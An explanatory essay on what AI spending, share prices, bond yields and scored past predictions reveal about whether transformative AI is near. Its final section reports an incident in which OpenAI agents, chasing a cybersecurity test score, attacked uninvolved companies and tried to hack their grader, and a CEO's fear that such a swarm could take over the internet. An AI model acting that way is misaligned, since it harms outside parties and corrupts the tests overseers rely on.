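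Fear of rivals is another reason to build. A company that earns $100 billion a year from its existing products might think that if it stays out of AI, there is a 20% chance that a competitor will take half of that profit for ten years. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the company could justify spending up to that much even if it thought AI would only move profits from one company to another. Gas investors bought into Edison's lighting company for the same reason. Ahamed thinks this reasoning can lead companies to overbuild together even when they all know they are doing it.

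How much a signal is worth also depends on who loses if the bet fails.

| Who is exposed | What they lose if AI revenue disappoints | What they need to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of the four big companies | Much of what the companies have spent, though their other businesses would go on earning | Customers will want the capacity, or rivals will take existing business |
| Shareholders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Everything they put in, and no more | Success would be big enough to justify long odds |
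| Bond funds, life insurers and private lenders | Part of their loans | Borrowers will keep paying interest |
| Chipmakers | Sales, guarantees and shares in their customers, all at once | Chips will keep their value for a few years |

Of the money invested in AI, debt is the weakest evidence about whether AI will be transformative, because a bondholder would earn the same interest whether AI remade the economy or merely sold well.

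The size of AI developers' contracts is weak evidence that they expect AI to succeed. OpenAI has signed about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments over eight years and doesn't expect a profit until 2029 or 2030. A hypothetical developer worth $50 billion could sign $500 billion of contracts. If AI takes off, its owners gain $500 billion. If it doesn't, the company goes bankrupt and they lose $50 billion, while its suppliers absorb the rest. The owners come out ahead on average if the chance of success is above about 9%, so they could sign the contracts even if they thought the company would probably fail.

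The most persuasive signals come from people who risk their own money and can't pass the loss to anyone else. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta, so about $18 billion of the roughly $140 billion it will spend this year is in effect his. That is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong. He was presumably also sincere about virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, and Meta has lost more than $70 billion since 2020 on the division that makes them.

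A forecaster might guess that the four companies had a 95% chance of spending this much if their leaders expected transformative AI by 2030, and a 65% chance if the leaders expected only strong demand and feared their rivals. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so if she had put a 20% chance on the leaders expecting transformative AI by 2030, she should raise it to 27%. Her estimate of whether transformative AI will arrive by 2030 should move less than that, because the leaders could be wrong.

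A smaller part of the spending seems to depend on the belief that transformative AI is imminent. The clearest case, if Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic's S-1, is the company's plan to build AI that builds better AI, because no current customer is asking for it. To infer what companies believe from their spending, a forecaster would want to know how much computing each one uses to serve customers and how much it uses to develop models far beyond what it can sell today.

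### Is the demand real?

Anthropic's sales are the best evidence that it is. Global Rift reports revenue of about $400 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025, and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's operations generated cash in the first half of 2026, so customers rather than investors were largely paying its computing bills.

The cloud companies' results point the same way. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Railway promoters in 1846 and telecom carriers in 2000 built for customers they expected to find later, while the AI companies have mostly filled the capacity they have built so far. The biggest spenders also have far less debt relative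 to their earnings than WorldCom did. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, gave a similar reason in August for not worrying much about the borrowing.

Sceptics reply that some of the demand comes from customers who haven't yet checked whether AI is worth the price. Morningstar's *Have AI's four horsemen arrived*, an investor's opinion piece, attributes much of Anthropic's growth to leaderboards at Meta and Amazon that encouraged staff to use as many tokens as they could. It argues that companies are now setting budgets and asking what they get for the money. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from two customers. As of December 2025, according to EconoFact, studies by the MIT Media Lab and McKinsey suggested that most businesses were not yet getting meaningful returns on AI.

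If Anthropic's two biggest customers halved their use, the company would lose about 12% of its revenue. That would be painful but small compared with its growth, since it earned more in one quarter than in the previous two combined. Leaderboards would have to be common across thousands of customers to explain growth on that scale. The studies EconoFact cites are also more than a year old and measured returns from much weaker systems.

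Future commitments are the sceptics' better argument. By the time it went public, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, roughly half of it by 2030. The half due by 2030 averages around $110 billion a year, compared with sales of about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Reuters, reporting on the company's draft filing in September, found that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of its computing contracts. *Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026) compares the boom to a bridge near Quebec City that collapsed in 1907 after its engineer lengthened the main span and nobody recalculated the bridge's weight.

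Forecasters can take it as settled that there is real demand for the data centers now running. It is much less certain that demand will pay for the ones due by 2028. Anthropic has been growing several times faster than the 64% a year that Warren and Gildea think the industry needs, but few companies of its size have kept up anything like that growth for two more years, and the contracts leave little room for a slow year.

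## What share prices and interest rates reveal

One reason to trust market prices over company statements is that traders lose money if they misjudge AI, while company heads may gain money by overselling it. But traders learn much of what they know about AI from the companies, so the two sources aren't fully independent. Prices are also hard to interpret. An expensive AI share might mean that investors expect large profits, will accept a low return, or only hope to sell to someone else for more.

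### How shares can crash when the technology succeeds

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), the economists Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi describe how share prices could soar and crash during a technological revolution even if every investor behaves sensibly.

At first only a few companies use the new technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. That uncertainty raises their share prices. Suppose Harrow's robots might one day do much more than pick strawberries. A Harrow share will pay a dividend of $1 next year, and investors want a 10% return. If the dividend then grew by 5% a year forever, the share would be worth $1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $20. But if growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth $12.50 in one case and $50 in the other, for an average of $31.25. Expected growth is still 5%, but fast growth adds more value than slow growth removes.

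Investors don't demand a higher return for bearing this risk, because Harrow is small. Someone who owns shares in a hundred companies would hardly notice if it failed.

If early results are good, investors might raise their estimate of the chance of fast growth to 80%, which would lift the share price to $42.50. The same results would lead other businesses to adopt the robots. Once farms, warehouses and hospitals all depend on them, a disappointment would hurt an investor's job and her other shares at the same time. She could no longer spread the risk, so she would want a higher return, say 12%.

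| Stage | Chance of 8% growth | Return investors want | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few users, nobody knows | 50% | 10% | $31.25 |
| Good early results | 80% | 10% | $42.50 |
| The whole economy adopts it | 80% | 12% | $22.00 |
| Fast growth confirmed | 100% | 12% | $25.00 |

The share price falls by almost half when the technology spreads, and it is 41% below its peak even after the robots have proved as good as anyone hoped.

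In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors can't see the fall coming because they don't know in advance whether the economy will adopt the technology. The pattern is visible only in hindsight, in technologies that did spread. Pástor and Veronesi found support for it in American railroads between 1830 and 1861 and in the internet boom. They expect the largest swings when a technology is very uncertain and spreads quickly, which describes AI well. But their model leaves out duplicate railway lines, heavy borrowing and WorldCom's false accounts, so it can't fully explain the earlier manias.

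If AI shares halved in 2027, a forecaster should look first at AI revenue. If revenue kept growing, the crash would mean that investors wanted a higher return or had expected too large a share of the gains. If revenue stalled because customers were cancelling, the crash would be a sign that AI was changing the economy more slowly than promised. Without the revenue figures, a crash should change her forecast only slightly. Suppose she thinks a crash by the end of 2028 is 35% likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2035, and 45% likely if it won't. A crash would then lower her estimate of transformative AI by 2035 from 20% to 16%.

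The timing of a crash could matter more than its size. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which a spell of optimism funds a large buildout. If the optimism ends too early, the economy slides back to where it started, but if it ends later, share prices fall and the economy keeps what it has built. AI equipment wears out within about six years, so the buildout may not protect the economy for long.

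### Statistical tests for a bubble

The most widely used test for a bubble looks for prices that grow explosively. In a bubble, buyers pay more than a share's underlying value only because they expect the gap to keep growing. If a share is $10 above its underlying value this month, it might be $11 above next month and $12.10 the month after. In an ordinary market, a high price today doesn't make a large rise tomorrow any more likely. The test searches many overlapping stretches of the price history for periods when the price tends to rise more the higher it gets.

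But a useful new technology can produce the same pattern. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated artificial share prices that contained a temporary technology boom but no bubble. The bubble test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the samples, but it did so in 93% of them with one measure of prices and in all of them with another.

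Using data from before each boom, they first estimate how share prices normally move with productivity, investment in information technology and the number of patents granted. They then remove that part from the boom's prices and test what remains for explosive growth. For the Nasdaq index, the ordinary test had found bubbles in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. The adjusted test found one only from December 1999 to March 2000, the last months before the peak. It found no explosive growth in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, whichever of 121 earlier periods was used for the estimate. Tesla and Apple still showed signs of a bubble when tested separately.

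The weak point is that a bubble can itself raise investment and patenting. An investor in 1847 who explained railway share prices by the amount of track under construction would have found little of the price left unexplained, because money raised in the mania was paying for the track. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and treat a positive result as solid and a negative one only as a limit on how much explosive growth is left. They also found that the link between technology and prices was unstable in both periods, and their data stop before the sharp rise in AI spending in 2026.

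Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue that no single test can show whether the AI boom is a bubble. They propose combining five kinds of evidence: how exposed each company is to AI, what its expected profits are worth, how its price has moved, how much hype surrounds it, and whether its spending will pay for itself. They reviewed other people's evidence and concluded in May 2026 that AI was "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They thought revenue justified much of the largest suppliers' market value, since Nvidia alone had taken in $81.6 billion in a quarter. They saw bubble-like pricing in speculative data-center projects, companies that sell AI applications at thin margins, and privately held developers of AI models.

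That last group included Anthropic, whose share price had risen further by the time it went public six months later. The rise doesn't show that Wang and Chen were wrong, because prices also keep rising in a bubble.

Any judgment that shares are overpriced depends on an estimate of what they should be worth. If a share costs $150 and an analyst's model values it at $100, either investors are overpaying or the model has missed something, and the statistics can't show which.

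### Grantham's case that it is a bubble

In *Valuing AI*, the investor Jeremy Grantham (2026) identifies bubbles without modelling profits. He calls any asset a bubble when its price, after inflation, rises two standard deviations above its long-term trend, which is rare in ordinary times. His firm, GMO, studied more than 300 such cases. In the stock markets of large developed countries, prices had returned to the old trend after every earlier bubble. The exceptions elsewhere were mostly in natural resources, such as oil after 1970, and in developing markets, such as India. Grantham thinks AI may matter as much as the railways did, and that this makes a bubble more likely.

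His former colleague Edward Chancellor, who wrote the second half of the essay, compares share prices with past earnings. In January 2026 American shares cost 40 times their average earnings over the previous ten years. That ratio has averaged 17.6 since 1880, and it was 32.6 just before the crash of 1929 and 43.5 at the peak in 2000.

GMO sells investment management, and a firm known for caution gains clients when people fear a crash. Grantham also had a book out that month called *The Making of a Permabear*. Still, anyone can check the ratio of prices to earnings, and GMO has been right before. In January 2000 it forecast that large American companies' shares would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the next decade, and they lost 3.5% a year.

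The argument has two larger weaknesses. Grantham concedes that American shares have not yet returned to trend since their peak in December 2021, so a client who followed the rule has already waited a long time. The rule also depends on the trend staying the same. Transformative AI would probably change it, as capitalism did in India, so a forecaster can't use the rule to judge whether this is the exception. Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. Chancellor put AI's revenue at under $50 billion a year, and Anthropic's sales alone have since passed that rate.

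### The interest-rate argument

Share prices are a poor gauge of transformative AI for another reason. Faster growth would raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. A government might seize the most important AI companies, and shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore look at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. They start from a standard rule:

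real interest rate = impatience + coefficient × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and it includes the chance that they won't be alive later. The coefficient measures how much they dislike being poor in some years and rich in others. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to die soon, so borrowers have to offer both groups more. Interest rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to bring abundance or extinction.

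If people discount the future by 1% a year and the coefficient on growth is 1, economic growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the usual benchmark for transformative AI in this debate, implies a rate of 31%.

Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump to 30% at once and stay there, and an 80% chance that it will stay at 2%. Applying the rule to average expected growth of 7.6% gives a rate of 8.6%, which is too high because it ignores the uncertainty. The table shows the results when investors weigh each outcome by how much they would value the money in it.

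| Length of the loan | No chance of 30% growth | 20% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.0% | 7.7% | 24.5% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 5.1% | 17.4% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 3.8% | 8.7% |

After 30 years of 30% annual growth, an investor would be about 2,600 times richer, and a bond payment would mean almost nothing to her. If she sees a 20% chance of such a boom, she buys a 30-year bond for the other 80% of cases and pays 20% less for it than she otherwise would. That discount raises the bond's annual yield by only about 0.8 percentage points. So long-term rates can show that investors aren't confident of a boom, but it is hard to tell from them whether investors see a 20% chance or none.

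The risk of bad outcomes lowers the rate further, because people save more when they might end up poor. Suppose the one-year investor also sees a 10% chance of losing 30% of her income, perhaps because AI takes her job, and a 70% chance of ordinary growth. The one-year rate then falls from 7.7% to 2.7%, which is lower than if she expected only ordinary growth.

In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used a fuller model in which transformative AI might arrive in any year. A 20% chance of its arrival by 2043 raised the 30-year real rate by 1.1 percentage points, and a 50% chance by 2032 raised it by 6.5 points. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so they concluded that investors were firmly rejecting the prospect of transformative AI within ten years.

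They also checked the rule against data from dozens of countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a percentage point on average. But expected growth accounted for at most 27% of the variation in rates and usually for much less.

Real rates have risen since then, but by less than the shortest timelines would imply. American 30-year inflation-linked bonds paid around 2.5% above inflation for much of 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that the natural rate, the real rate that would remain after temporary shocks had passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. According to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still explaining in March 2026 why Silicon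 Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

### What bond yields do when a new model comes out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so economists have also studied how bond yields change when AI news arrives. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding it to the end. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If investors took these releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger, yields should have risen under the rule.

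Bond yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the probability of seeing falls as large by chance was about 4% within 15 trading days of a release. Over 30 days it was 13%, which is much weaker evidence.

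They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast when general AI will arrive. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected it sooner, and barely moved after the other 13. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the wider stock market moved unusually in either group.

People have interpreted these results in opposite ways. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution about an earlier version of the study, answered "No". In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the prices of assets that have nothing to do with AI.

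In the simplest model, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. On the first reading, expected growth would have fallen by 1.5 points over 30 releases with nothing to offset them, which is most of the growth Americans normally get. Investors surely didn't become that gloomy during an AI boom. On the second reading, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by about three points, so it must have been at least 3% to begin with. Neither reading is easy to believe, which suggests that the simplest model is wrong.

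Christensen and Rudebusch found a change in the same direction using a shorter window of three days. Their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around 26 AI releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the natural rate's rise since 2020, and news from the Federal Reserve explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest of the rise a puzzle.

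### Objections to reading timelines from rates

Perhaps too few investors have thought seriously about transformative AI for their views to affect bond prices. Chow and colleagues reply that investors would then be missing a very large profit. They estimate that if long-term real rates were three percentage points too low, traders could make about $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds alone.

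But someone who believes in transformative AI has less reason to make that bet than it seems. If she is right, she collects her winnings when everyone is already rich, or never collects them because everyone is dead. She could profit earlier if other investors came to agree with her, but she might have to cover losses for years before they did. She could instead borrow now and spend the money, but a few thousand engineers doing that wouldn't move a market worth tens of trillions of dollars.

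Another possibility is that the gains will go to few people. If AI makes the owners of AI companies rich while everyone else worries about their jobs, most savers will want to save more. Chow and colleagues answer that wealthy people have more influence on markets, and that the whole economy couldn't grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

Caleb Maresca of New York University has since built a model in which interest rates fall despite faster growth. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to almost zero. The extra annual return that investors demand to hold shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi report a related study that fits this account, in which the economist Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell when companies released proprietary AI models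 and rose when they released models that anyone could download. One possible reason is that models anyone can run spread the gains more widely.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest a different reason for the falls in yields. Faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer, so yields would fall on good news about AI. However, the price of insurance against an American default mostly didn't react to the releases, and Christensen and Rudebusch still found falls after removing the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds.

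Government debt also pushes rates up, while ageing populations and cautious savers push them down. Chow and colleagues think the effect of a jump to 30% growth would outweigh all of these, and it would if investors were confident the jump was coming. But in their model a 20% chance of it adds only 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate, about the size of the rise since 2020 that economists can't fully explain.

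A 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 is therefore consistent with bond prices. A forecaster who is 80% sure it will arrive within ten years disagrees with the investors who hold most of the world's money, and should be able to explain what they have missed. She may have a good answer, since investors in 1999 believed a false growth figure that a few researchers had already corrected. Investors are also bound to lag behind when the best evidence is inside AI laboratories. But the people most likely to tell her that the laboratories have such evidence are the heads of AI companies, who have a financial interest in the claim because they own shares.

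## How claims about AI have fared so far

Bond investors and the heads of AI companies disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and most of the dates on either side are still years away. But the dates for many smaller predictions about AI have already passed, so anyone can check who predicted better.

### Choosing the predictions

Anyone can make a group look foolish by picking its worst guesses, so the rule for picking has to come first. The table below includes a prediction only if it meets three conditions:

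- Its date fell no later than December 2026, and outsiders could tell whether it had come true.
- The speaker committed to something by saying "will" or "probably", giving a number, or setting a public goal. "Could" and "may" don't count, because no outcome can prove them wrong.
- No speaker appears more than twice.

The predictions come from company heads, a sceptic, and forecasters with little or no money at stake. They aren't a random sample, because people mostly remember the boldest predictions, so the table is better evidence of which way each group misses than of how often.

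The company heads in the table are Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX. The only sceptic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who criticises the AI industry in his newsletter, so the table is weak evidence about sceptics in general.

The forecasters are a more mixed group. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades forecasts from a 2022 contest between subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The non-profit evaluator METR asked economists and machine-learning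 researchers to predict the result of an experiment on programmers.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed: Tesla's first paid rides came in June 2025, with an employee in each car | Tesla's own launch |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | Musk, who later moved the date |
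| Amodei, March 2025 | In "three to six months", AI "is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for the industry | Companies' own figures |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Met: AI systems solved open problems in mathematics | Mathematicians |
| Altman, October 2025 | Goal of "an automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, on the company's definition | OpenAI |
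| Marcus, August 2024 | The AI bubble would collapse "days or weeks from now, not months" | Autumn 2024 | Missed: AI shares went on rising | Share prices |
| Marcus, January 2025 | "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | End of 2025 | Met | No leading developer claimed otherwise |
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | Best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems: 12.7% | June 2022 | Too low: 50.3% | Published scores |
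| 2022 tournament | Chance of AI reaching gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | End of 2025 | Too low: two systems did so in July 2025 | Olympiad markers and former medallists |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI would solve 85% of a standard set of software problems | Mid-2025 | Too high: about 75% | Published scores |
| METR's experts, 2025 | AI tools would cut experienced programmers' time on a task by 38–39% | 2025 | Too high: tasks took 19% longer | METR |

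### Company heads were early

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025, a month after his deadline, Google reported that AI was generating nearly half of its new code. The same month, Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the code inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. In his 2026 policy essay, he wrote that AI models now write "most of the code at major AI companies". The prediction came roughly true for AI developers within about a year of its deadline. Nobody has good figures for the share of AI-written code at the banks, hospitals and governments that write much of the world's software.

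The share of code written by AI also overstates how much of the work AI does. If AI types 900 lines of a 1,000-line program while an engineer spends the day deciding what the program should do, AI has written 90% of the code but done much less than 90% of the work.

Musk's errors were bigger. His robotaxis arrived about five years late and in far smaller numbers than he predicted, and Tesla raised over $2 billion from investors within two weeks of his robotaxi prediction. In March 2024 he thought AI would probably outsmart any single human in 2025. Eighteen months later, in September 2025, the event was still about a year away, as Fortune (2025) reported that he expected AI to pass the smartest human "by next year". That deadline falls this month. AI has overtaken people in many fields since then, but Musk never said which test would settle the question.

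Altman has the best record of the three, partly because he promised less. His predictions looked only six to eighteen months ahead and concerned matters on which OpenAI already had unpublished results. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had succeeded with the research intern.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, similarly judged Amodei largely accurate about what AI would be able to do and less accurate about its effects. The errors about capabilities in this group are mostly about timing. Adding a year to Amodei's date would have made his forecast fairly accurate, but no fixed correction would have done the same for Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis.

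### Sceptics called a stall too soon

Sceptics most often claimed that progress had stopped. In June 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest of visual puzzles that people find easy, announced that progress toward AGI had stalled. Six months later an OpenAI model scored 87.5% on their puzzles, using enormous computing power. In November 2024 Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told AFP that the "bigger is better" approach was reaching its limit. The article, *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* in Hürriyet Daily News, also quotes Altman's reply that "there is no wall."

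Luccioni had a point that it was getting harder to improve models by training them on more text, which had been developers' main method. But developers then found large gains by training models to reason through problems at length. Showing that one method won't work doesn't rule out others. Similarly, Preece was right about low-resistance lamps but wrong about electric light.

The same mood returned a year later. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that "AGI fever is breaking" and that Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term". That autumn the AI pioneer Richard Sutton called language models a "dead end", and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said AGI was about ten years away. According to Fortune (2025), Karpathy considered even this forecast optimistic. It can't be proved wrong until 2035. But the belief that progress had slowed soon looked wrong, because eleven months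 after Karpathy's interview the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for a slowdown on the grounds that progress was too fast.

Marcus was wrong about when the bubble would burst but right that 2025 would pass without AGI. He deserves only a little credit for the AGI forecast, since the same forecast would have been right in every year since 1950.

### Forecasters with nothing to sell underestimated AI on tests

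Superforecasters, who had the least reason to exaggerate, underestimated AI's test scores the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 2022 forecasts with results on three standard AI tests, covering competition mathematics, exam questions and the reading of long passages. Experts had given the scores that AI achieved a 21%, 25% and 44% chance, respectively, while superforecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035.

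The superforecasters' four misses amount to little more than one large mistake about the speed of progress, because the same advances lifted every score. If the results were independent, the chance that superforecasters gave to all four would be about 1 in 32,000, whereas a single event that forecasters thought 2.3% likely could be bad luck.

Superforecasters did about as well as the other group over all 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, on subjects from nuclear weapons to climate. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so superforecasters didn't underrate technology in general. Good forecasters start from how fast things have changed before, which works for most questions but fails when the rate of change itself jumps, as it did for internet traffic in 1995. People who had made their reputations by doubting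 dramatic stories were probably the slowest to notice. The tournament found no clear link between accuracy on these near-term questions and how worried people were about AI in the long run, so the results don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

Forecasters with no stake have also overestimated AI. *AI 2027* predicted that software agents would improve a little faster in mid-2025 than they did. The METR experiment was a much bigger surprise. METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks on software they knew well and chose at random whether to allow AI tools on each one. The tools slowed the programmers down, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR has since said that newer tools probably do save time, so the result is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026. But it shows that people can use AI every day and still misjudge how much it helps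 them.

### Capability came first, economic effects later

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research who then worked part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, AI reads some kinds of scan as well as specialists do. The number of radiologists has still held steady or grown, according to Torsten Slok, quoted in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026). Hinton was much closer to right about the scans than about the jobs, because radiologists also talk to patients and doctors, and hospitals order more scans when scans get cheaper.

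Altman admitted the same mistake in May 2026, saying he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and had expected it to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs "by now". Rogelberg also cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people in the jobs most exposed to AI stay unemployed. Technology companies had announced over 115,000 layoffs by late May, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Some blamed AI, but a company that hired too many people in 2021 might also prefer that explanation.

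Amodei made a similar concession in August, when critics accused AI companies of bad marketing. He said the most accurate criticism was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to Fortune (2026). Saying so two months before publishing a prospectus was against his company's interest, so a forecaster should believe him.

AI sales, by contrast, grew much faster than planned. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for annualized revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. By the third quarter of that year, its annualized revenue was already about $68 billion. Anthropic had the most to gain from a high forecast, yet its target was less than half of that figure. Meanwhile, the effects on jobs that economists could measure were still small.

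The heads of AI companies have predicted what AI systems can do more accurately than independent forecasters have, but their predictions of how soon those abilities would change employment were much too early. A forecaster who treated the two kinds of claims as one would call the company heads either vindicated or discredited, depending on which kind she looked at.

### Predictions nobody can score

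Most of what company heads say about AI fails the rule at the top of this section. In September 2024 Altman wrote that it was "possible" the world would have superintelligence "in a few thousand days", and that it might take longer. Three thousand days is over eight years, and his caveat allows for any later date. A year later he said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future". In January 2025 Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected AI to be "a sort of midlevel engineer" that year, but two honest people could watch the same system at work and disagree about whether it was one.

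Amodei is more precise than most and defines powerful AI. Parts of his definition, such as proving unsolved theorems, are easy to check, but people will disagree about others, such as writing extremely good novels. The period he usually gives, 2026 or 2027, also has another year left.

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Rogelberg reports this as 50% of white-collar jobs, omitting both "entry-level" and the time frame. The original warning can't be proved wrong before 2030, or even then, because Amodei said only that AI "could" eliminate the jobs.

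### Seventy years of early dates

Researchers were overestimating the pace of AI progress long before anyone sold shares in AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, and the theorem took much longer. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The expert systems of the 1980s did useful work, such as checking computer orders, but their owners had to keep rewriting the rules. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Most often, the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked no different from those of amateurs or from those that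 had already failed.

Simon was a professor with no AI company to promote, so financial interest can't be the only reason people name dates that are too early. His record is a reason to expect today's dates to slip too. But current systems can already do a good part of what was on his list, while the machines of his day could do almost none of it. People now also name dates only two or three years away and can point to a measured trend, so it will soon be clear whether they were wrong.

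### Warnings from the people selling the product

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, the heads of four rival laboratories asked for AI development to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening.

Amodei had rejected a pause in 2023 because he thought models were too weak to teach researchers much about safety. He said he changed his mind because progress inside the laboratories had sped up and because of an incident in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, attacked Hugging Face and another company that had nothing to do with the task. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm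 could take over the entire internet.

Industry leaders' calls to slow AI development could be read as claims against their own interest. On the Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3%, those of its rival AMD fell 4%, and those of the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk fell about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The next day, Nvidia's head told a conference that companies should "run as fast as you can", Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports.

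But Nvidia hadn't made the call, and the companies that had weren't obviously hurt by it. Tiarsmith (2026) found in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* that shares in three of the biggest chip buyers rose that morning, including Alphabet, which owns Hassabis's laboratory. Investors may have thought that a slower race would cost less. Albergotti (2026) argues along these lines in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may be a poor sales pitch.

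Anthropic could take only the first of the three steps in Amodei's essay alone, by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two needed the cooperation of rivals, governments and eventually China. President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, and a request commits a speaker to very little if they expect it to be refused.

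Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but discounts his proposals because Anthropic was ahead in the race, the proposals would make rivals do what it already did, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was then preparing to tell investors that its potential market was worth over $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. David Sacks, a former Trump official, wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow down on their own, it would show that they were after regulatory capture.

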